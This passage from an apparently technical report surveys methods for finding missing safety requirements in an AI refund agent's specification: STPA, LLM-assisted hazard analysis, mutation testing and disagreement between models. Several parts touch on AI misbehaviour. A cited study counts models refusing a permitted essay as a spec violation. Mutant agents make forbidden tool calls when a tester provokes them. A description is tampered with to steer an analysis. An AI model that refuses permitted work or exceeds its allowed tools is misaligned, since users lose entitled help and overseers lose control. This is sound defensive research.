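The STPA worksheet helps explain why the analysis missed the failed switches. The analyst had listed 14 commands and signals, such as "apply brakes" and "reduce torque", but not switching between braking modes. In STPA, the analyst checks only the listed actions against the four ways of being unsafe, so an action left off the list is never checked. The analyst might have identified the attacker by asking how someone could fake each signal.

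STPA explained causes better than FMEA. For most hazards, it identified several causes, including late or missing communication between parts, while FMEA often recorded only "software defect". This detail helps an audit because an auditor can turn a specific cause, such as a lost confirmation, into a rule the agent can follow. FMEA is better for setting priorities because it scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. STPA has no scoring step, although an analyst can rank its results by the losses they trace back to.

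Because each method had only one analyst, the differences may be due to the people. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had five years in research. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* has the same problem. In it, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other methods that treat a workplace as a whole system. Four analysts each used a different method, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate.

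Two other comparisons concern requirements more directly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues cite, Fleming, Leveson and others applied STPA to a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean and found 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which engineers also often consider suitable for software-heavy systems, and concludes that STPA is the better choice.

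These studies moderately support using STPA to look for missing requirements, but they also give good reason not to rely on it alone. None of them measured how many of the omissions in an existing specification STPA would find, which is what an auditor most wants to know. The 19 requirements are the closest evidence, but recall can't be calculated from them without a full list of what the official analyses lacked.

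### An AI agent inside a company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. AI companies say they identify hazards mainly through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and Mylius argues that a systematic method would leave fewer gaps. Mylius started from an existing argument that such an agent would be safe and looked for causes of harm that the argument didn't address.

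Some of the causes it found were technical, and others were human or organizational, such as commercial pressure to keep working after a security incident. An analysis of the software alone could easily miss that kind of cause. It appeared here because the control structure included people and teams as controllers. Including them would also help in an audit of the refund agent, because staff might approve large refunds on a busy day without reading them.

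The paper demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its recall. Mylius listed 18 hazards and analyzed one of them, then chose four unsafe control actions to illustrate a range of causes. The earlier argument was a sketch that did not aim to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

### What the four ways leave open

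Leveson and Thomas call the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe "provably complete". This is plausible for a given action, because the controller either gives the command or doesn't. If it does, and a hazard follows, the command was wrong in that context, came at the wrong time, or lasted for the wrong length of time. Any case that doesn't fit the other three ways counts as giving the command in the wrong context, a category broad enough to hold almost anything.

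That breadth also weakens the claim. "The agent issues a refund when it shouldn't" covers unverified orders, late returns, double payments, split claims and requests from thieves. An analyst who has thought of only the first can fill in that cell of the table and move on. The method prompts the analyst to look for contexts but doesn't supply them. Analysts can be more systematic by listing conditions and going through their combinations, but, as with the condition table, they will miss any condition that nobody lists.

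The claim also assumes that the analyst has the right inputs, which the proof does not cover. If nobody names "a customer loses money" as a loss, H2 may never appear. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and recording any loss that the analysis deliberately excludes. The list of controllers and actions can also have gaps, such as the missing switch between braking modes. An analyst who takes the actions from the draft will miss whatever the draft omits, so it is better to take them from the agent's list of tools. If a tool can change a customer's payout account, that action needs its own analysis even though the draft never mentions it.

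Even STPA's developers were concerned about its lack of structure. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, noted that the method had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. The Handbook gives more guidance, but two analysts can still follow it correctly and get different results, because they can word a hazard or draw the control structure differently.

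Two checks can expose some of the gaps. Every unsafe control action should trace back to a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas advise that if an important one doesn't, a hazard is probably missing from the list. An auditor can also check each rule in the draft against the finished analysis. If no constraint corresponds to rule 4, for example, either the shop doesn't need the rule or the analyst has forgotten that customers' data can leak. Neither check helps with a requirement that is missing from both the draft and the analysis.

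### Effort and when to stop

Estimates of the effort vary. The students needed more time for STPA than for the other methods, whereas Sulaman and colleagues judged that it took about as long as FMEA, though they timed neither precisely. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, the report on the first half of their comparison, calls the effort moderate. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be worth the effort, although it is easier to see in hindsight what would have prevented an incident.

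Learning the method also takes time. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, puts full training at about 40 hours of hands-on instruction and warns that people who have had only a short tutorial will produce superficial analyses. That is a lot for a small shop, though a refund agent has far fewer actions to analyze than an aircraft.

The work can also expand quickly. The analyst must ask at least four questions about every action, each question can have several contexts, and each context can have several scenarios. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so the analyst can't drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation.

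An analyst can stop refining a cause once there is an effective way to deal with it, according to Fleming and colleagues, cited by Sulaman and colleagues. For example, if the refund agent looks up the first payment after every timeout, the shop doesn't need to know whether the network or a server lost the confirmation. FMEA has no such stopping rule, because it starts from a list of all possible failures, including those that lead to no hazard.

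No similar rule applies to the losses, actions and contexts. Leveson and Thomas describe the method as iterative and expect later steps to send the analyst back to earlier ones. A team could stop when another pass adds nothing new, but the same people working from the same diagram tend to run out of ideas at the same point. If time is limited, it makes sense to start with the actions that are hardest to undo. For the refund agent, this means analyzing "issue refund" in full before "ask for the order number". If there is time for a second pass, the shop will probably gain more from a new control structure drawn by someone else, or from a different method, than from the first analyst going over the same table again.

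## Language models as hazard analysts

A team without time for a full STPA could have a language model carry it out. The model would look for requirements that another model left out of the draft. Researchers have tested models on hazard analysis since 2023, but mostly by counting wrong entries, although missing entries matter more for an audit.

### Early tests with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested ChatGPT on a hazard analysis of a water heater. They drew the control structure and told the model which events were dangerous, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They combined each control action with STPA's guide phrases to make 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water too hot. They had no human analysis for comparison, so they rated every word of the answers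 themselves.

Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something useful and 46 contained an error. As the researchers added valves and a heat exchanger to the system, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. They didn't count missing causes. A wrong "no" would drop a cause from the analysis, but the word count doesn't separate it from other mistakes.

The experiment's prompt stated that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that statement, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water freezing. The statement kept the experiment simple, but an auditor looking for missing requirements should leave it out.

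Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses with human analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand, focusing on unsafe control actions. When they gave ChatGPT only the names of the system and the method, it found some unsafe control actions that the human analysts had missed, but missed some that they had found. When they prompted it separately for each step, it found everything on the human lists and more, even when no expert reviewed its answers between steps. Expert review added further entries.

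The human lists were easy to match. The list for the brake command had four entries, and one was little more than a statement that a missing brake command causes a hazard. A model can produce that entry by restating the guide phrase.

Qi and colleagues also found that a prompt that spelled out STPA's format raised the share of correct entries by about 9 percentage points over a plain request. But that prompt produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than a general one that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The general prompt is probably better for an audit, since a reviewer can delete a wrong entry more easily than think of a missing one.

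### Completing an analysis that people started

The results look much better in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), but the model had less to do. People supplied the losses, hazards, control structure and some sample answers for the aircraft wheel brake system from Leveson and Thomas's Handbook. GPT-4o then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and reviewers familiar with STPA rated them.

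| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers were lenient about the scenarios. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the Handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios linked to one of those. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers still rated all 22 useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o may have seen the Handbook in training.

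The table gives no information about missing entries, because the researchers fixed the number at 50 in advance and didn't compare the results with a full list.

They did measure recall on a different task, deciding which hazards could lead to which losses. GPT-4o judged 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems and found every link in the Handbook. Its precision ranged from 50% to 100% across the systems, and some of the apparent false alarms were links the Handbook had missed. For example, the Handbook doesn't connect exposing a nonpatient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Each pair was a closed check, which models tend to handle well. An auditor could similarly have a model look for the rule in the draft that enforces each constraint and report any constraint without one.

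### Long lists and generic hazards

Models are also good at producing many candidates. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using language models to help apply STPA to everyday products that use machine learning. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, GPT-4o helped them identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

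The researchers would not have thought of some of these hazards themselves, such as recommending trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This breadth is useful at the start of an STPA, where overlooking a loss can mean missing everything the analysis would have derived from it. The refund shop could ask a model who else has a stake in refunds, and might learn that its payment service penalizes shops with many disputed payments.

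But Hong and colleagues had no expert analysis to compare with, and the long list needed further work. They used the model to merge the 1,159 hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. Merging hazards can lose requirements. The hazard about sensitive areas and hazardous conditions combines harm to nature with harm to hikers, so someone could write a rule about storms, mark the entry as covered and overlook nesting birds. Other entries describe a missing feature, such as a central dashboard for monitoring performance, rather than a dangerous state of the system. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and they conclude that developers still have to judge which hazards matter.

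A generated analysis can also be accurate but too general. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that uses records of past events to write hazard reports for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites. A GPT-4 judge compared 20 reports with the corresponding work plans and gave them average scores of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. The completeness score was lower because the reports covered the major hazards but missed some specific to the facility. Judge models are poor at detecting omissions, so this score is only a rough indication.

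### What a missing control action takes with it

People supplied the control structure in the studies by Diemert and Weber and by Raeisdanaei and colleagues. If the model has to produce the structure, a single omission can cause many later entries to be missed.

Suppose the refund agent can take five actions: issue a refund, send a message, look up an order, pass a request to a human, and change a customer's payout account. STPA has four guide-word questions for each action, which makes 20 in total. The draft never mentions payout accounts, so a model that takes the actions from the draft lists only four. It then answers all 16 questions for those actions, and the finished table has no empty cells even though the four questions about changing payout accounts are missing.

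One of the four lost questions is when changing the payout account would be unsafe. A model would probably answer that it is unsafe when the person in the chat is not the account holder, which would reveal the risk of account takeover. If each of the four questions had led to two contexts and each context to three loss scenarios, the missing action would remove 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 scenarios.

Other mistakes spread differently:

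- If the model overlooks one context, the analysis loses one constraint and its scenarios.
- If it overlooks a hazard, the questions remain but their answers change. Without the hazard that a customer's refund goes to someone else, the model could conclude that paying a thief is not unsafe.
- If it leaves out a feedback path, such as the payment confirmation, it may never consider what happens when that feedback gets lost.
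- If it invents an action, the table gains four useless questions, but a reviewer can see them and delete them.

The missing action would be in the refund agent's list of tools. For a physical system, someone usually has to extract the components from documents. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) measured how well models do this. They gave four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 100 patents and asked them to list every sensor and actuator (a part that acts on the world, such as a valve). They combined the answers to up to four differently worded queries, then had the model check each candidate against the patent.

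| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.656 | 0.573 |
| Two queries | 0.878 | 0.331 |
| Four queries | 0.921 | 0.169 |
| Four queries, then four checks per candidate | 0.814 | 0.738 |

A single query missed about a third of the components. A second query recovered most of those, and further queries added little. The checks removed a lot of noise but also discarded more than a tenth of the real components the queries had found. The paper's discussion gives the method's limits as about 92% recall and 74% precision, but no single setting achieved both.

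Most of the remaining noise was duplicates. A patent may call the same part a "front radar" in one place and an "obstacle detection sensor" in another, and models often failed to match the two terms. For an audit, keeping the longer list and having a person merge the duplicates would be safer than letting the model discard candidates.

Chen and Fleming also give a formula for how the number of cases depends on the components:

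number of cases = 4 × (*A* + *C* × *A* + *S* × *C* × *A*)

where *S*, *C* and *A* are the numbers of sensors, controllers and actuators. The three terms cover faults that start at an actuator, at a controller that commands an actuator, and at a sensor that informs such a controller. The 4 stands for four types of fault. These differ slightly from the Handbook's, with "wrong magnitude" in place of "wrong duration".

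In their example, a self-driving car with three sensors, one controller and three actuators has 4 × (3 + 3 + 9) = 60 cases. If the model misses one sensor, 48 cases are left, but missing one actuator leaves only 40, so a single omission among the seven parts can remove a third of the analysis. Losses also multiply along a path, so a model that finds 81% of the sensors, 81% of the actuators and every controller covers only about 66% of the paths from a sensor to an actuator.

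### A slot for every question

Once the components are known, an ordinary program can list the cases by combining them. When Chen and Fleming asked models to describe all the safety concerns in a patent, they got about 4 per patent, while a program that generated the combinations produced about 111. These combinations are cases to consider, not confirmed dangers, and duplicated components inflate the number.

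Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for STPA, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. A model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. The tool then creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and guide-word type. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a combination by mistake or for lack of space.

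The slots depend on a control structure that the model wrote freely, and models differed greatly in how much they put into it. On an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o averaged 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. In another test on a single system, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude 248, or 12 and 62 control actions at four entries per action. Both tables would have looked complete, though some of the difference may be due to how finely Claude divided the actions.

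Repeating the analysis with the same model may not reveal the problem. When Tetteh and colleagues reran four of their five models on the three physical systems, the number of entries usually changed little. A model that produces a short list may therefore produce a similarly short one next time.

One slot per question also limits the number of contexts the tool can record. The earlier analysis of "issue refund" found five contexts in which giving the command is unsafe, including an unverified order. If the model enters the unverified order in a tool with a single slot for "given", the other four are left out. Tetteh and colleagues describe their tool as complete "by construction", which is true of the four types but not of the contexts. An auditor who builds such a tool should let the model add as many contexts as it can to each slot, and have someone who knows the business review them.

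### Applying STPA to the tool itself

Tetteh and colleagues also analyzed their own tool for hazards. They found, for instance, that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, and that the model could change between runs without anyone noticing. They used these findings to derive eight principles for running the tool, including logging every call to the model and recording the model's version.

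They then tested whether models would find the same principles. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, touched on all eight in their analyses, while two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, covered three.

The prompt already contained the eight principles, so this result doesn't really measure recall. The models weren't just repeating the principles, however, because the weaker pair produced none of the eight when it analyzed physical systems with the same prompt. Even with no principles in the prompt, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 over three runs on the tool. But the scoring program only searched for key phrases, so longer texts tended to score higher. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 66 words to 490 without adding a component, the weaker pair's score rose from four to eight. Tetteh and colleagues say the most important remaining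 check is scoring by human experts.

Their evidence on prompting is firmer. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented safety standards or skipped guide words, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 rules specific to STPA, such as listing which control actions remain to be analyzed, raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. General principles about being helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

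### Missing context in automotive analysis

Car makers use a related method, Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), under the safety standard ISO 26262. The analyst describes how a malfunction could cause harm in a particular situation, then rates how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avoid it. The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or a lower class called QM. The standard sets no special safety requirements for QM.

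In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much of this analysis as they could and concluded that expert review was still crucial. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on a benchmark of 3,000 cases from industrial projects, with answers by certified safety engineers. Each case states the malfunction (unintended drive force) and details such as the road, weather and speeds. The benchmark therefore measures how well models analyze a known malfunction, not whether they would think of it.

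The models nearly always identified the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. They did much worse at describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation, and none scored above 0.2 on this. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 meters ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. It left out the distance, which was in the input, and the slope, which is not in the scenario printed in the paper. These details affect whether the driver has time to react.

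The ratings were also unreliable. In another case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could probably cope and assigned level B, but the model rated the situation uncontrollable and assigned D. That mistake would create unnecessary work, but a rating that is too low can cause an omission. On average, the models assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had rated A to C, and a hazard rated QM could lose its safety requirement even if the model had described it correctly.

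Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering raised this share to 41.0%. Reasoning had helped judges find missing facts in the clinical-note study, but a team can't assume that it will help with every step of an audit. An auditor also shouldn't rely on a model's risk ratings to decide which hazards to drop. Wu and colleagues found that a simple rule-based program rated severity and people's ability to avoid harm better than most of the model and prompt combinations they tested.

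### Recall against an independent list

None of the figures above measures recall for a complete hazard analysis that a model did unaided, checked against unsafe control actions that experts had listed independently. Qi and colleagues came closest, but they used short lists and reported no recall figure. Chen and Fleming measured recall only for components, and Wu and colleagues gave the model the malfunction. Completing an analysis is easier than starting one, because the person who drew the control structure has already decided which actions to consider.

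Studies of other methods leave the same gap. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out stand-alone analyses with STPA and another method that analyzes the system as a whole. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive, but both models' analyses had weaknesses. To make HAZOP results more reliable, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompts, domain-specific training and better reasoning.

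In FMEA, researchers have studied what models can add to an expert's list of failure modes. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that Xu used ChatGPT on products such as electric scooters and car seats and found failure modes that human analysts had missed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to look for new failure modes in radiotherapy planning. Additions like these are a good reason to run a model alongside the experts, but they don't justify replacing the experts, because they don't show how much of the expert list the model would have found by itself.

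A team that already has an expert STPA of one of its systems could measure how much a model misses. The team would give the model only the material the experts started with, have it carry out all four steps, and compare its unsafe control actions with theirs. Scoring the control structure separately would show how many omissions began there. The experts' list will have gaps too, so the team should also check whether the model's analysis covered incidents that happened after the experts finished.

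## Comparing a draft with observed behavior and with faulty systems

A system's code, an older test suite, the manuals for its tools and the log of past failures may reflect requirements that the draft lacks. An auditor can compare the draft with these records and ask about the differences. This works only if the records didn't come from the draft. Tests generated from the draft share its gaps, so comparing the two won't reveal them.

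### Using code and tests to find gaps in a specification

*Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* (Ji and Xu) presents FAST, a tool that makes this comparison for formally verified programs. Engineers write the specification for such a program in logic, and another program, the verifier, proves that the code meets it. The proof doesn't cover behavior the specification leaves out.

Ji and Xu reason that the specification, the code and the tests all come from the same requirements but are usually written by different teams, who are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the code and the tests both reflect an intention that is absent from the specification, its absence is probably a mistake.

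To find such cases, FAST creates mutants, which are versions of the system with one small, deliberate fault in the code, such as a plus replaced with a minus. It runs both the verifier and the tests on each mutant. In Ji and Xu's introductory example, a function adds 1 to every number in a list, and the specification requires every number in the result to be 1 higher than before. A mutant that also deletes the last number still meets this specification, but it fails a test in which 0, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3. The specification is missing a requirement that the list keep its length.

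A mutant can have five outcomes:

| Meets the specification? | Passes the tests? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The specification omits something the tests check |
| Yes | Yes, and they exercise the changed behavior | The gap is deliberate |
| Yes | Yes, but they don't exercise the changed behavior | Unclear, so a person must decide |
| No | Yes | The tests have a gap |
| No | No | Both work as they should |

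Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a program for a digital currency. FAST found 404 places to change, and 16 mutants met the specification. Thirteen of these exposed real omissions, which have since been fixed. The tests identified eight of the 13, and people had to judge the other five. Of the three remaining mutants, one behaved exactly like the original and two showed deliberate gaps.

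One omission resembles the refund agent's double payment. After each transaction, the code adds 1 to a number in the customer's account, which prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction again. No rule required this step, so a mutant that left the number unchanged passed verification, although a unit test caught it.

The second trial was on s2n-tls, Amazon's software for encrypting internet connections, which has 6,772 places where the code can be changed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so FAST keeps the mutants that come closest to passing verification and changes them further. In 72 hours, it found 348 that passed. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and confirmed that 21 revealed omissions in the specification. They had favored mutants that failed tests, so the share that reveal omissions is probably lower among all 348.

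Specialists wrote both specifications, so these results show that careful human work can leave such gaps, but they don't show how many a model would leave. The three records may also be less independent when a model writes the draft. For example, a programmer might make the refund agent look up the first payment after a timeout, although the draft doesn't require it. A mutant without the lookup would obey all five rules but fail a timeout test left over from the shop's previous system, which would expose the missing requirement. If one model wrote the rules, the code and the tests, all three might lack the lookup, and no mutant would expose the omission.

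### Disagreement between models

An auditor can also compare a draft with what different models do when they follow it. The models should behave alike in cases the draft settles, but their answers may differ in cases it leaves open, because each model has to rely on its own default behavior.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half. The model must choose between doing the task as requested and serving the interests of the business. The researchers generated over 300,000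 such scenarios and collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

To score disagreement, they had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favors it). They then matched each model's answer to a point on this scale and calculated

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

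where the standard deviation measures how far the models' scores spread around their average. Suppose five models act as the refund agent, and a recently bereaved customer returns a jacket on day 45. Their answers score 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for compassion and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for consistency. The standard deviations are 2.3 and 1.2, so disagreement is 2.3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high, which means that at least two answers are three or more points apart.

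The researchers then had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec and decide by majority vote. All five models failed together on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers divided scenarios more finely by disagreement, the figure rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest. The paper's headline, that violations are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree, comes from these two comparisons and so applies only to cases where all five models fail. The share of scenarios in which at least one model failed rose from 24% to 82%.

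If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may conflict or be impossible to follow. But at least one answer complied in about 90% of the scenarios with the strongest disagreement, so many disagreements may only mean that some models ignored a clear rule.

Differences between answers can also point to a missing rule, even when every answer complies with the specification. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused, but some suggested safer forms of protection while others offered no alternative. The judges found all the answers compliant, so the Model Spec, as they read it, doesn't settle what a model should offer after refusing. Only OpenAI can decide whether that is an omission or a choice it meant to leave to the model.

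The violation rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed with one another on only 68% to 77% of answers. If any one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed in 49.4% of the scenarios with the strongest disagreement, instead of 9.7%. Some of the judges' disputes are useful to an auditor, such as one over whether an educational example of a bank's lending formula needs a disclaimer about financial advice.

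*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has a clearer example of disagreement caused by an omission. Three leading models used a detailed written constitution to label conversations as harmful or harmless, and 191 disagreements remained. At least 15 involved the assistant abusing the user, where the constitution didn't specify who the target of abuse had to be. More than 20 came from a conflict between rules about slurs and exceptions for education.

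An auditor should compare strong models, since a weak one creates disagreements that have little to do with the specification's wording. When the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged too much in 93% of cases, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exceptions that followed.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Models can agree because they share a tendency, even if the draft doesn't cover the case or requires something else. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. That reading is disputable, since the Model Spec also has principles about accuracy, but the models' agreement doesn't show whether it is correct.

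Five models acting as the refund agent might likewise all retry after a payment timeout, because retrying is common practice. The disagreement score would be zero, even though the shop could pay a refund twice with any of the models.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a similar case in formal specifications. A model repeatedly translated a programming task into each of two formal languages, and most translations within each language agreed. Comparing translations across the two languages revealed two plausible readings of how to handle an empty word, and the user had to choose between them. An auditor can also vary the model, the prompt and the format of the rules. This may make the drafts less likely to share the same assumptions, but agreement between them wouldn't prove that a draft is complete.

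### Nine faulty refund agents

Testers more often use mutants to measure a test suite. They build many faulty versions of a system, run the suite on each, and calculate

mutation score = (mutants the suite catches) / (mutants it could catch)

The denominator leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test could catch them.

Suppose a tester starts with a version of the refund agent that meets all nine requirements and builds nine mutants, each of which breaks one requirement. The tester then runs the 20 tests written from the draft.

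| What the mutant does | Caught? |
|---|---|
| Refuses a valid refund of $40 | Yes, by a test of rule 1 |
| Pays refunds over $100 without a human | Yes, by a test of rule 2 |
| Pays without verifying the order | Yes, by a test of rule 3 |
| Reveals another customer's data | Yes, by a test of rule 4 |
| Pays before stating the amount | Yes, by a test of rule 5 |
| Handles late returns at random | No |
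| Pays again after a timeout | No |
| Pays a $240 return as three claims of $80 | No |
| Pays a thief who has taken over an account | No |

The suite catches five of the nine mutants, so the mutation score is 56%, which is also the draft's recall. For each mutant that passes every test, the tester checks whether the draft contains a rule against what the mutant does. If so, the suite needs a better test. Otherwise, as with the other four here, the draft is missing a requirement.

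But the tester had to know about the last four requirements to build the mutants that break them. A tester who worked only from the draft would build the first five mutants, catch them all and report a score of 100%, which would be as misleading as the draft's perfect rule coverage.

FAST partly avoids this problem because it changes code mechanically, regardless of what each line is for. It can remove the payment lookup even if nobody has thought about timeouts. But it can change only existing code, so it can't remove a lookup that the agent never had.

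Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made mechanical changes to ten multi-agent systems. In one, an airline's customer-service system, a first agent passes each request to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats. The changes included removing or redirecting these handoffs, giving agents the wrong tools, lifting restrictions and deleting instructions.

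Three simple test suites stood in for ordinary testing practice. The best, modeled on a developer's quick checks, caught 72% of the 983 mutants whose actions differed detectably from the original's. A suite modeled on benchmarks of whole tasks caught 56%. The three suites did worse on mutants that could make a forbidden tool call, catching only 40% to 56% of them. Such a mutant might allow the agent that answers questions to change seats, which the agent rarely does unless a request prompts it to. A fourth suite, which had a test for every handoff, tool and restriction, caught all the mutants by construction.

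Mutants in which the researchers deleted a restriction had the lowest scores, 19% to 28%. The researchers attribute this to agents seldom using a new freedom. But by their definition, the tool stayed unavailable in these mutants, so the forbidden calls are better evidence for that explanation.

Tests of ordinary claims are therefore unlikely to expose a missing prohibition for the refund agent. A tester has to give the agent a reason to take the forbidden action, for instance by posing as a customer who asks to split a $240 claim into three.

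A model can also suggest faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes prompts that give a model a program and its tests. The model looks for gaps in the tests, plans a small fault, and works through each test to check that it would miss the fault. Given the refund agent's 20 tests, a model might find that none involves a timeout. The tester no longer depends on a fixed list of changes, but is still limited to the faults the model suggests.

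### Rules that are too weak or too strong

A mutation score is a single number, so it doesn't show what is wrong with a specification. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, developed a more detailed measure for formal specifications of Java functions. Such a specification has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the function has to handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true of the result. Either part can be too strong or too weak:

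| Part | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Rejects an input that the function handles correctly | Accepts an input on which the function fails |
| Postcondition | Rejects a correct result | Accepts a wrong result |

Spec-Harness has a score for each of the four faults. It takes correct pairs of inputs and results from a working version of the function, then creates wrong results by altering the correct ones, for instance by adding 1 to a number. A verifier checks whether the specification accepts each pair. If the verifier can't prove that the specification accepts or rejects a pair, Spec-Harness leaves that pair out.

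In one example, a function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification for it passed verification but had two faults. Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become *some* capital letter, so it would accept Q as the result for b. Its precondition excluded valid inputs such as a plus sign. The specification scored 0.36 on an existing mutation metric. Removing the bad precondition raised the score only to 0.39, so the score was little help in deciding what to repair.

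Misu and colleagues applied Spec-Harness to nearly 15,000 specifications that had passed verification, about 95% of them written by models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the result. Overall, 65% accepted at least three quarters of the correct results, 40% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and 36% did both. Weak specifications, which accept too many wrong results, were therefore more common than ones that rejected correct results, and weakness is the fault that resembles a missing requirement.

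Feedback from Spec-Harness also helped models write better specifications. On one set of 120 functions, the share of specifications that met both standards rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from 52% to 62% for Anthropic's Claude Code. These results come from examples that the agents had not seen. But Claude Code's specifications passed verification less often after the feedback, partly because stronger claims are harder to prove.

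The scores are approximate. When two people rated 100 specifications, the combined measure matched their judgment of overall adequacy in 67 cases. Spec-Harness also uses the working function as its standard of correctness, so if the function lacks something the customer needs, a specification that describes it perfectly will have the same gap.

### Deriving one answer from the specification

In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri use a simpler check. They write a small example whose right answer is obvious, such as sorting 3, 1, 2, and try to prove the answer from the specification alone. If the specification is too weak, the proof fails even when the program gives the right answer.

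They had AI agents write such tests for AutoCLRS, a collection of 52 textbook algorithms that agents had programmed, specified and verified. The tests exposed notable gaps in eight specifications. One of these, for a hash table (a structure for storing and finding data), described what happens when the table accepts an item and required the table to stay unchanged when it refuses one. But it didn't restrict when the table could refuse, so a table that refused every item, even when empty, would have met the specification.

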